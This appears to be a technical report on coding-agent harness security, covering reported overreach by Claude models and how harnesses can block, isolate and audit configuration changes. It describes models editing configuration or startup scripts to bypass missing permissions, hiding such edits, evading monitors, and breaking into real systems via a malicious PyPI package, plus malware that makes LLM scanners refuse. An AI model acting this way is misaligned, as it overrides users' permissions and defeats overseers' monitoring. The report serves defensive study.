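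These labels are interpretations that can be wrong, and the researchers applied them to a session that already looked like a cover-up. But the labels fit the model's own description of its plan, and concealment seems the most likely explanation.

The motive is clearer in a second episode, which didn't involve configuration. An early version accidentally saw an answer it wasn't allowed to look up, used it without telling the user, and reasoned in writing about how to avoid suspicion.

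Anthropic reports that in internal testing, early versions did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. Both figures include only the cases Anthropic caught. In tests, an early version was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing.

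Open overreach was probably more common than covert action. Monitoring found that fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses) included an attempt to get round a restriction to finish a task. Some early versions also started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, and one tried to change where a running MCP server sent its data. Anthropic says the attempts to get round restrictions were never subtle and often didn't work.

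Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times to address this behaviour and added tests for it. It says the final version is greatly improved but hasn't completely lost these tendencies. It urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to undo.

### A similar change that the agent reported

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a technically very similar case. During a test of its abilities, the model lacked permission to edit the files its task required, so it added code to a startup script. The code would later give the model access and then clean up after itself.

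This time the model clearly labelled the change in the script, left a note about removing it, and told the user about it in its final message. In its reasoning, the model considered whether a human reviewer would find the change "appropriate or alarming" and concluded that a reasonable person would prefer a transparent workaround to a failed task.

This case differs from the Mythos Preview one mainly because the user of Mythos 5 could learn what had happened from the agent's report. Someone who saw only the altered files could easily put the two cases in the same category.

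Reporting the change didn't make it authorised, because the user only found out afterwards. The model had relied on its own judgement of what a reasonable person would want. It treated the missing permission as a fault in the test. That may have been correct, but people also withhold permission on purpose.

Anthropic saw workarounds of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of completions and found none that the model had hidden from the user. However, its summary of the same monitoring mentions rarer instances of the model "covering its tracks". That phrase may refer to the clean-up itself or to other kinds of cases.

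But the system card lists a case in which Mythos 5 tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. In tests on Anthropic's own systems, every Claude model sometimes hid that it had seen data it wasn't supposed to use, although Mythos 5 volunteered this much more often than earlier models. None of these cases involved configuration, but they suggest that concealment was not limited to one early version of one model.

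### What later models did

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) both describe rare overreach in internal use. In the Mythos 5.1 cases, the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

| Model | What the agent did | Reported frequency | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Changed a configuration file to gain access | Clear cover-ups in under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | Yes |
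| Mythos 5 | Changed a startup script to gain access | Under 0.001% of completions | No, it told the user |
| Opus 5 | Tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions | Monitoring found no evasion of oversight |
| Mythos 5.1 | Got round safety filters or broken permission hooks; started agents with permission checks off | Under 0.01% of completions | Monitoring found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight |

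Anthropic's finding of no long-term deception by Mythos 5.1 doesn't exclude a brief cover-up within one session. The company said almost the same about Mythos Preview, whose early versions did cover up some of their actions.

The frequencies are upper limits, so they don't show which model overreaches most. Users may also encounter overreach more often than the frequencies suggest, because a long session contains many completions. If an agent overreached at random in exactly 0.01% of completions, about one in a hundred sessions of 100 completions would include an instance.

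### Four break-ins without concealment

Concealment is a poor guide to how much harm an agent does. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on. That error in the tests is the only configuration problem Anthropic describes.

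In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions, and no goal beyond the exercise.

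In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed everything was simulated. In the assessment, it says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

To test the explanation, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, altering the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same results without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

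This matters for the configuration cases too, because a code comment is only the model's account of its reasons. Telling the user what changed is more useful, because the user can check that whatever the model's motive was.

The finding of no concealment holds better for the models' actions than for their candour. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers said that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning was persuasive enough to make the attack seem simulated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

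Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But it searched for signs of internet access, so the result doesn't cover unauthorised configuration changes in sessions without that access. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident.

METR, which evaluates AI models, will investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new rules for such tests. By default, tests must run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and someone must verify the setup before every run.

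### Why deliberate tests don't give a rate for ordinary use

Developers also create situations that might lead a model to misbehave. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios. Some continued real sessions in which a model had already behaved badly. Anthropic says the scores reflect the choice of scenarios as much as the level of concern, and are useful mainly for comparing models.

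When Anthropic recreated parts of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The exercise had no solution within its permitted scope, so the model could succeed only by breaking the rules. Few ordinary coding tasks are like that, so the 80% figure is almost no help in estimating how often an agent would misbehave when asked to correct a label.

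Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The Mythos Preview cover-ups were discovered during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour round of testing had missed the model's most worrying behaviour. Anthropic explains that its automated tester struggles to imitate very long sessions, that rare behaviour shows up only in large samples, and that the short deadline focused attention on blatant failures.

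Models also sometimes recognise tests. Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting a test in 7.6% of its turns in the main set of test conversations, but in about 0.3% of turns in a sample of real Claude Code sessions. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion. Still, a model might behave differently when it suspects a test.

Monitoring real work avoids some of these problems, but the published figures come mainly from Anthropic staff, who may give agents harder tasks and more freedom than most developers do. The Mythos 5 figures also include test sessions, one of which produced the startup-script case. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require data from ordinary developers' sessions and an estimate of how many cover-ups the monitor misses.

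## What can a harness block or isolate in advance?

Until the developer trusts the folder, a harness can block most of what a project would start automatically. It can also make an agent ask before editing well-known configuration files. It can do much less about build and test scripts, because running them is part of the agent's job. The main protection against harmful scripts is to limit what they can reach, with a sandbox or a disposable environment. Claude Code lets the user decide whether to use either one.

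### Settings a project can't choose

The simplest control is to ignore certain settings when they come from a project's files. According to Anthropic's October settings guide, a project's files can't start a Claude Code session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. Before version 2.1.257, they could still specify the mode that skips checks, and in that case the user saw the red warning that Adversa AI described.

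Several of Claude Code's rules let a project add restrictions but not remove them. For example, Anthropic's settings reference describes a setting that stops Claude's file tools from reading anything outside the project. A project can turn it on, but can't turn it off if the user has turned it on. A project's rules against running a command apply immediately, while its rules allowing one take effect only once the user trusts the folder. This inconveniences teams very little, since few need a project to weaken a developer's own restrictions.

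Environment variables are harder to restrict because there are so many. Claude Code ignores a long list of them in project settings, including those that determine where it stores its files and sends records of its activity. Anthropic extended the list in versions 2.1.251, 2.1.282 and 2.1.290, which fits Datadog's view that such lists are never complete. A team that used project settings to send activity records to its own server could also lose those records after an update, with no notice in an unattended run.

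For most other settings, a project's file overrides the user's general settings. For example, a project can choose the mode that accepts file edits without asking, even if the developer normally approves each one. The developer can override the project's choice in a personal settings file for that project or on the command line.

### Adversa AI's proposals and the case against them

Adversa AI recommends three changes to Claude Code in response to TrustFall:

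- **Ignore approvals from the project.** A project could no longer approve its own MCP servers or allow commands to run without a prompt. This would apply to both settings files in the project folder, including the one meant for personal settings.
- **Ask about MCP servers separately.** The prompt would explain the risk, and the default answer would be no.
- **Ask once about each new server.** Claude Code would do this even if the user's own settings already approved the server.

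Teams that wanted to share servers would have each developer opt in through their user settings.

The main objection to Adversa AI's plan is that teams share configuration for good reasons. Under the plan, each new colleague would have to approve the team's servers and permitted commands by hand. The plan would also work badly in cloud sessions, which don't read a developer's user settings. An organisation could send its settings to those sessions centrally, but a small open-source team probably couldn't.

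User settings apply to every project, so they are also a risky place for these approvals. A developer who approved all project servers there for one team's sake would also approve those in a stranger's project. Adversa AI's third change is meant to catch this, but it would identify each server by name, the same weakness that caused MCPoison in Cursor. An approval should also cover the server's full command.

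Another objection is that frequent prompts train people to accept them. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of permission prompts, which supports this somewhat. But a team's servers probably don't change often, so one question per new server would add few prompts. Asking about every hook, skill and permission rule would be much more tiring.

The separate prompt is the strongest proposal. Claude Code already has one for MCP servers, so Anthropic would mainly have to stop project configuration from answering it for the user. Teams could still share server definitions, and each developer would only have to approve them once.

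### Settings only an administrator can change

An organisation can override Anthropic's defaults itself. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that an administrator can place on each machine or send from a central console. These override project, user and command-line settings. Developers with administrator rights can also use them to protect their own machines.

Adversa AI advises using these managed settings to turn off automatic server approval and to lock the lists of approved servers and allowed commands. Turning off automatic approval should work, because that setting is either on or off. Locking the lists is less certain to work, because Claude Code normally combines lists from different settings files, according to Anthropic's October guide, so a project could still add its own entries to the administrator's.

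Anthropic's June settings guide describes three separate settings that restrict Claude Code. One makes Claude Code apply only the administrator's permission rules, another blocks hooks from users and projects, and a third makes it accept only the administrator's list of permitted MCP servers. The hook setting would also block a team's formatting hook, so an administrator would have to install that hook centrally or do without it.

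Anthropic recommends storing these settings on the device because the operating system can then stop the user from changing the file, but cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic can't read that file. A company that runs sessions both on its devices and in Anthropic's cloud therefore also needs a policy that the cloud sessions can read.

When a company sets policy in more than one source, Claude Code by default takes most rules from the highest-ranked source and ignores the rest without a warning. If the company locks hooks in a file on each machine and later sends a policy from the console that only chooses a model, the hook lock could stop working. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to combine the sources instead.

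### Waiting for consent and calling Git safely

If a harness starts nothing from a project until the user agrees, a developer can safely open a folder to inspect it. But useful features don't work until then, which is why Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off. This protection ends once the user agrees, and it doesn't help in unattended runs, where there is no one to ask. Claude Code applies a project's environment variables at startup in unattended runs.

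Git needs extra care because a harness may call it many times in the background. Manifold advises agent makers to turn off executable settings on every such call, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Git accepts temporary settings for a single command, so turning them off this way doesn't change the project or affect the developer's own use of Git. The Hacker News reports that the review command in vulnerable versions of goose already passed Git one temporary setting, but it only affected how Git displays file names.

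Turning off the file monitor makes Git slower on large projects, since Git then has to check for changes itself. Filters are harder to turn off. If a filter removes Ana's home town from a settings file before Git stores it, Git needs that filter to compare her copy with the stored one. Without it, Git could report a change she hadn't made.

Blanking the file-monitor setting worked in grith's test, but the Codex flaws show that a harness must also handle hooks and filters. The safest design is to run Git only after the user trusts the folder, with the settings the harness doesn't need turned off. Manifold also advises users who receive a project as copied files to check its `.git/config` for settings that name a program before they start an agent.

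### Files an agent can't quietly change

Claude Code protects against the write route with a list of *protected paths*, files and folders that it treats more carefully than the rest of the project. Anthropic's November guide to permission modes lists `.git`, `.vscode`, `.husky`, `.devcontainer` and most of `.claude`, along with shell startup files, `.npmrc`, `.mcp.json` and the settings of several build tools.

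What happens when Claude tries to change one of these files depends on the permission mode, as Anthropic set out in September:

| Mode | Change to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A second model decides |
| Only pre-approved actions | Claude Code refuses |
| Permission checks off | Claude Code allows it |

An ordinary rule that allows edits doesn't override this protection. But when Claude Code asks for permission to edit a file in the project's `.claude` folder, it can offer to allow every edit there for the rest of the session. A user who accepts in order to fix one hook also allows later changes to the others.

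Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default, so the second model usually makes the decision. That model doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages Claude has read, which makes it harder for hostile text to influence it. But it does receive `CLAUDE.md`, which a hostile project's author could have written. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". Users who want a firmer rule can start Claude Code with the `--restricted` option, which prevents the second model from approving changes to protected paths.

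The list can't include every file that can run code. It omits `package.json` and test files, presumably because agents edit them all the time. It also omits the configuration folders of Codex and Cursor, so a team that uses several agents should add its own rules against editing those folders.

Protecting files by name also has limits. Cohen and colleagues found that Cursor's rules protected Git's usual folder but missed Git data stored under another name. They also found that an agent could change a copy of the Python program inside the project, which the editor's Python extension then ran outside the sandbox. Cursor has fixed both flaws. Cohen and colleagues recommend that harnesses require explicit approval when an agent changes anything that starts programs on the developer's machine, and that editors limit the automatic searches that run programs they find in a project.

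A sandbox can enforce the rule more strictly than a prompt. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a program that can confine Claude Code or a single helper, blocks changes to shell startup files and to a project's Git hooks, Git configuration and MCP file. The operating system enforces this, so it also applies to scripts that the agent starts. This also makes some legitimate scripts fail. For example, the weather app's `prepare` script adds a hook and a filter to Ana's Git configuration, so it would stop with an error unless she allowed that change.

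### Putting the helpers in the sandbox too

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on, it confines the shell commands that Claude runs, but Anthropic explains that MCP servers and command hooks still run outside it. The same formatting command therefore has more access when a hook runs it than when Claude does.

The remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime or another isolated environment, so that the limits also apply to its helpers. This takes more work because each helper may need its own exceptions, and each exception weakens the sandbox's protection. For example, a server that looks up weather stations needs access to the station database and may need a password for it.

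Even for Claude's own commands, the built-in sandbox has some permissive defaults:

- If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- If it blocks a command, Claude can ask to run that command again outside it.
- Commands inside it can read most of the computer's files, including those that hold login keys.

Users can change all three. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder for a credential and insert the real value only when the command contacts an approved site. Neither a hostile script nor the agent then receives the real credential. But users have to list each credential they want protected, because Claude Code protects none by default.

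Package managers such as npm 12 and pnpm now also block dependencies' install scripts. They don't block the project's own scripts, so those still need a sandbox.

### Disposable environments

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that the developer deletes when the work is done. It helps even when every other control fails, because it contains little worth stealing and a hostile program running in it can't stay on the developer's computer. Anthropic recommends turning off permission checks only in this kind of isolated environment, without internet access.

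The environment usually still needs some credentials, since the agent has to contact its model and may need to push changes to GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the company's cloud service handles pushes. The sandbox holds a limited credential, and a program outside the sandbox checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing only to the agreed branch. That program then adds the real GitHub token, which the agent never sees.

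Developers can undo much of this protection for convenience. If they copy their login keys into the container, any hostile program that runs there can read them. Sharing a folder with the host computer lets the agent write to the host's files again. Access to Docker can also let an agent run programs outside its own limits, as the Pillar Security series showed.

Even with a well-designed environment, the developer has to spend time reinstalling the project's packages and may miss their usual settings. That seems well worth it for a stranger's project. For a project the developer works on every day, keeping one container for it and rebuilding that container regularly probably makes more sense.

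### How the products compare

The table combines Anthropic's documentation with published tests and fixes for the other products. "Available" means the product has the control, whatever its default. A product marked "Not checked" may still have the control.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust check before project code runs | On, except in unattended runs | On | Optional in the editor; on in the command-line agent | Optional | On |
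| Separate approval for MCP servers | On, but a trusted project can approve its own | Absent in August 2026 | On in the editor | Absent in May 2026 | Absent |
| Protection against the file-monitor flaw | On | On | On in the command-line agent | Not checked | On; Git waits for trust |
| Protection for configuration files | On; the permission mode determines how | Optional | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
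| Sandbox for the agent's commands | Optional | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| MCP servers inside a sandbox | Optional | Not checked | Absent in the command-line agent in May 2026 | Absent in May 2026 | Not checked |
| Administrator settings | Optional | Available | Optional for Workspace Trust | Not checked | Not checked |

The entry for Codex's administrator settings rests on PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security company's page of ready-made policies.

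No product in the table is clearly the safest. Codex prompts the user about hooks but not about MCP servers, while Claude Code does roughly the reverse. VS Code has a strong trust check, but a developer who accepts it gets no further prompt about the project's MCP servers.

### The formatting hook in two setups

Suppose the weather app includes the harmless hook that runs Prettier after each edit. Ana tries the project first on her ordinary computer, with Claude Code's default settings, and then in a disposable container that holds a fresh clone and all of Claude Code. The container has none of her login keys and can reach only Anthropic, the npm registry and GitHub, through a checking program like the one in Anthropic's cloud service. Both sessions use auto mode.

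| Step | Ordinary computer | Disposable container |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens the folder but hasn't trusted it | The hook doesn't run | The same |
| Claude edits a JavaScript file | Claude Code allows it without asking | The same, but on a copy |
| The hook runs Prettier | It can reach Ana's login keys, her other projects and the internet | It can reach the copy, the container's own credentials and the permitted sites |
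| Claude runs `npm install` | npm skips unapproved scripts; the others run with Ana's access | The same scripts run, with the container's access |
| Claude tries to change the hook | The second model decides | The same |
| Claude runs `npm test` | The tests run with Ana's access | The tests run with the container's access |
| Claude pushes its changes | It could use Ana's access to other repositories | It can push only to the agreed branch |
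| Ana finishes | Changes to her files and Git settings remain | Only the pushed changes remain |

The container blocks few of these steps, and if the project is harmless, Prettier changes the same quotation marks with or without it. The container would matter if someone had replaced Prettier with a hostile program. On Ana's computer, that program could steal her login keys or add a command to her shell startup file. In the container, it could still copy the app's code or misuse the credential for the model, so Ana should use a credential with a low spending limit.

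The changes that Claude pushes can also carry configuration out of the container. If they include a new hook and Ana downloads them into a folder she already trusts on her computer, Claude Code can run that hook there without asking again. She should check changes to hooks, tasks and scripts on GitHub before downloading them.

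## How can a harness audit what changed and what ran?

A harness can record the executable configuration before and after a session, compare the two records, and trace each program that ran to the setting that started it. Claude Code provides several of the components for this, but a team has to combine them. Most of the work is telling hostile changes from ordinary ones, because developers, installers and agents all edit these files for legitimate reasons. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of a complete audit, though researchers have tested some of the methods it would use.

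### The procedure

1. List the executable configuration at every scope: project, user and administrator, along with Git's local settings and the shell startup files.
2. Work out which settings are actually in force.
3. Fingerprint each definition and the files it calls.
4. Record whether the user, the repository or the agent wrote each change.
5. Compare the configuration before and after the session.
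6. Link each program that started to the configuration that caused it.
7. Review any change that nobody can explain, and restore the earlier version if necessary.

Suppose Ana clones the weather app and her agent runs `npm install`. The `prepare` script adds a linting hook and a filter to her Git configuration, and the comparison shows two new entries. The process record shows that the agent started npm, npm started the script, and the script wrote the entries. The script matches a commit that a colleague reviewed, so the audit can attribute both entries to the repository. If the same entries appeared after a session with no install, Ana should investigate them.

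Restoring the old settings automatically would be a mistake here because it would remove the filter, and Ana's home town could end up in her next commit.

### Finding the settings in force

An audit needs to cover the developer's home folder as well as the project folder. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes how the Mini Shai-Hulud worm also searched the home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents. The worm added its own session-start hook and left the existing hooks working, so the developer saw nothing broken. A review of the repository would not find that hook. An audit also needs to handle different configuration formats. The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) reads nine for MCP servers alone. It can also report differences from a saved baseline.

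In Claude Code, several files can also set the same option. Some files override others, but lists of permitted commands are combined. According to Anthropic, the `/status` command shows which settings files Claude Code loaded, but not which file supplied each setting. An auditor has to work that out from the installed version's rules for overriding and combining settings.

Those rules are easy to get wrong. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) searched 3,171 public repositories for risky agent configuration and checked the results with a separately written program. Both programs flagged blanket permission to run `find`, a file-search command that can also start other programs. But Claude Code doesn't extend that permission to the forms of `find` that start programs or delete files. Because both programs made the same mistake, the check didn't catch it, and the researchers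 had to withdraw 62 findings.

### What a fingerprint covers

Tenable recommends storing a hash of each agent configuration file and stopping the build if a file no longer matches its hash. This would catch a new hook in a project's settings. Like Codex's hook review, it would miss a rewritten script unless the script has its own hash.

Downloaded programs leave a larger gap. Among the 1,063 projects in Kapner and colleagues' main sample that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named a server package without specifying an exact version. If the package's maker releases a new version, the next session may run it even though no file in the project has changed. Teams can close much of this gap by specifying an exact version.

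Tenable also recommends mandatory review of any change to agent configuration before it is merged. This is sensible, but Tenable's list of files omits `.vscode/tasks.json`, which the same family of worms used. The review also can't cover settings in a developer's home folder, because those never pass through the repository.

### Who wrote the change?

Cohen and colleagues recommend that harnesses record whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. An alert for every edit by an agent would be of little use because such edits are common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 106,279 commits that touched instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, and found signs of AI involvement in 24.5% of them.

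Estimates of the share of commits written by agents are probably too low. A common sign of an agent's work is a line at the end of the commit message that names the agent. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, points out that commits without this line may also come from an agent. An attacker can also leave the line out or write a false one. A harness can keep better records because it carries out the agent's edits itself. It can store each edit with the user's request and the material the agent had read by then.

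The program that writes a file may not have determined its contents. When Ana downloads a colleague's changes, Git saves the new hook to her disk, but the colleague wrote it. A useful record therefore includes the program that saved the file and the origin of the text, such as a reviewed commit with the same contents.

### Changes that disappear before the session ends

Comparing files only at the start and end of a session misses anything the agent adds and then removes. The early version of Mythos Preview added code to a configuration file and then deleted it. A harness therefore also needs to watch the files while the agent works.

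Claude Code has two hook events for auditing file changes. `ConfigChange` fires when a settings file, a skill or an administrator's policy file changes. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, this event reports the type of configuration and sometimes the file's path, but the reference doesn't list who made the change among the details. `FileChanged` fires whichever program changed the file, but only for files that someone has told Claude Code to watch. A team that wants to track changes to VS Code tasks would need `FileChanged`.

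A `ConfigChange` hook can also stop Claude Code from applying a change to the current session. The new text presumably stays in the file, so a later session could still load it. Claude Code records the block only in the debug log and shows no message to the user or Claude, so the hook should send its own alert.

The audit hook needs protection too. Anthropic's hooks guide places its example in the user's settings, where any program with the developer's access could delete it. An administrator can instead put the hook in managed settings, where users and projects can't turn it off.

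### Why the logs belong somewhere else

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. Claude Code keeps its session history in the same home folder as the user's settings, so a malicious hook or MCP server could normally alter both, even with the sandbox on.

The remedy is to send records to another machine as they are made. Claude Code can do this through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for activity records, though Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, notes that users have to opt in. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, an administrator can fix the destination, and a project can't redirect the records. Even with the destination fixed, a project can still turn off one kind of record, such as the event log, unless managed settings or the developer's launch options specify it.

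If the receiving machine accepts only additions, a hostile program can't erase records that have already arrived. It might still stop new records or send false ones, so a session that produces no records should raise an alert.

Teams should keep the original records as well as any summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. Full logs take up a lot of space, and they can contain passwords, as Cursor's October incident showed. Teams therefore need to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

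### Linking a program to the setting that started it

Operating systems record which program started which, and this record is the usual way to link a program to an agent. For example, a detection rule from Elastic (2026) raises the priority of a security alert if the suspicious program, or the program that started it, is a coding agent.

One clue is rarely enough to identify a suspicious program, because agents start Git and MCP servers all day and each clue alone would raise many false alarms. Datadog Security Labs recommends combining the chain of parent programs with the program's full path, working folder, environment variables and start time. The full path matters because a program named `git` might be a copy that came with the project, as in the Cursor flaw of July 2026. The start time matters because a program that started before the first request can't have resulted from anything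 the user asked for in that session.

Claude Code records an event for each decision to allow or refuse a tool request, but it includes the command's text only if the team turns on an extra option. When a stored rule made the decision, the event doesn't identify the rule or the settings file it came from. Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could send an event that identified the rule's source, but Anthropic has since removed that event. A server that the harness starts automatically isn't a tool request, so it presumably produces no such event.

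The chain of parent programs also breaks on the write route. If an agent adds a task and VS Code runs it the next morning, the resulting program's parent is VS Code, not the agent. Cohen and colleagues instead propose recording what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then started something. This method needs no list of dangerous filenames, so it could catch kinds of configuration that nobody had thought to list.

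The proposal is hard to apply in practice because ordinary development also relies on handoffs. When an agent edits the weather app's code, the preview server outside the sandbox runs it a second later. A monitor that flagged every such case would flag most ordinary work. It would have to focus on programs that the user didn't ask for and hadn't seen start before, and Pillar has published no figures on how well its product does this. Datadog and Tenable also sell products related to their advice, and neither gives detection or false-alarm rates for it.

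### What each method sees

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File scanning | Risky or hostile definitions, including ones that have never run | Code stored elsewhere, unfamiliar kinds of configuration, and who wrote an entry |
| Change comparison | Any difference in a listed file, even one that looks ordinary | Entries that were hostile from the start, files not on the list, and changes reversed between checks |
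| Process monitoring | Programs that actually ran, whatever started them | Hostile entries that haven't run yet, and harm done through text alone |

A team might want to combine scanning, process monitoring and comparison because each has limits. If a new hook runs an innocent-looking script, for example, a scanner may not flag it, and process monitoring can't detect it until it runs. A comparison would reveal the hook immediately, but it would flag a harmless formatting hook in the same way.

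### How well the methods do in tests

Most tests of file scanning use skills, so they provide little evidence of how well it works on hooks, editor tasks or Git settings. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compared existing scanners on 80 hostile and 60 harmless skills, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) did the same with 3,944 hostile and 4,000 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Study | Hostile skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
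|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |

These scanners either flag a large share of harmless skills or miss most hostile ones. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the sample, as the two results for Cisco's scanner with a language model show. A scanner can have a low rate simply because it seldom flags anything, as *SkillGate* (2026) notes of one competitor.

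Running a skill in a controlled environment and checking what it does seems to work better. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that its tool caught 96% of hostile skills and flagged 4% of harmless ones, but these figures come from the paper's own test of the tool.

Attackers have also found a way to stop scanners that use a language model. Tenable discovered malware with a comment full of requests for weapons instructions, which can make the model refuse to analyse the file. If the model refuses, the harness should send the file to another kind of check.

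No comparable rates have been published for change comparison. The closest thing is a ready-made rule, Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, which raises an alert when a program that hasn't recently changed an agent's configuration does so. Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium and lists software updates, new editor extensions and project downloads among the likely causes of false alarms. The rule runs only on Windows and macOS and doesn't cover VS Code tasks or Git settings. Because it flags unfamiliar programs, it would presumably also miss a hostile edit by an agent that often changes its own settings.

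Process monitoring has had the most thorough test. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, each in its own container, and attacked many of them. They kept two kinds of evidence, the agent's transcript with its list of tools and a log of system calls. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server.

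The researchers scored detectors by how often they ranked an attacked session above a normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On attack types missing from its training data, XGBoost, a standard machine-learning detector, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both kinds of evidence. The default rules of Falco, a common monitoring program for Linux servers, scored 0.572, so a company that already monitors its servers can't assume that the same rules will work for agents.

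Which evidence helped most depended on the attack. These are average scores for ten detectors that had seen similar attacks in training:

| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking secrets through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with the audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Persistence in several stages | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

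The second row is a good reason not to rely on the transcript alone, though it rests on only 11 attacked sessions.

King and colleagues' recordings each ended when the container stopped, so they could not show an editor running the agent's file the next day. The researchers also left out agents built into editors and assumed that the agent didn't interfere with the recorder. Scores fell by 0.081 to 0.179 when they also counted sessions in which hostile material was present but the agent never used it. A planted hook that hasn't run yet is such a case, so process monitoring can't replace checking the files.

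The scores also don't show how many false alarms a team would have to deal with, since that depends on how rare attacks are.

### How provenance reduces false alarms

Suppose the weather app's team and its neighbours run 1,000 agent sessions in a month, during which people and tools make 50 legitimate changes to executable configuration and an attacker makes one hostile change. If the harness flags every change, the team gets 51 alerts, and only one of them (about 2%) is for the hostile change. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take eight and a half hours to review, almost all of it spent on harmless hooks and updated settings.

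Suppose the harness also keeps provenance records, which explain 45 of the legitimate changes. Of these, 30 match reviewed commits and 15 match edits that a developer made by hand. Six alerts remain, and one of them (about 17%) is hostile. The review takes an hour, and the team has a much better reason to read each alert carefully.

| | Legitimate changes flagged | Hostile changes flagged | Share of alerts that are hostile |
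|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 50 | 1 | About 2% |
| Only changes that provenance doesn't explain | 5 | 1 | About 17% |

This calculation assumes that the harness doesn't clear the hostile change on the basis of its provenance records. It might do so if an attacker used a colleague's stolen account and a hurried reviewer approved the commit. It might also do so if it cleared everything an agent wrote during a session the user had started, since an agent following hostile instructions works in that kind of session. The harness should therefore clear a change only if its exact contents match something a person reviewed or asked for.

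A team might not notice if its records led the audit to clear attacks. Suppose the audit wrongly cleared one hostile change in five. Over five such months, the team would review 29 alerts and find four of the five attacks. About 14% of the alerts would be for hostile changes, instead of 17%. The alerts would look nearly as useful as before, so the team would have to plant harmless test changes to find out how many attacks the audit misses.
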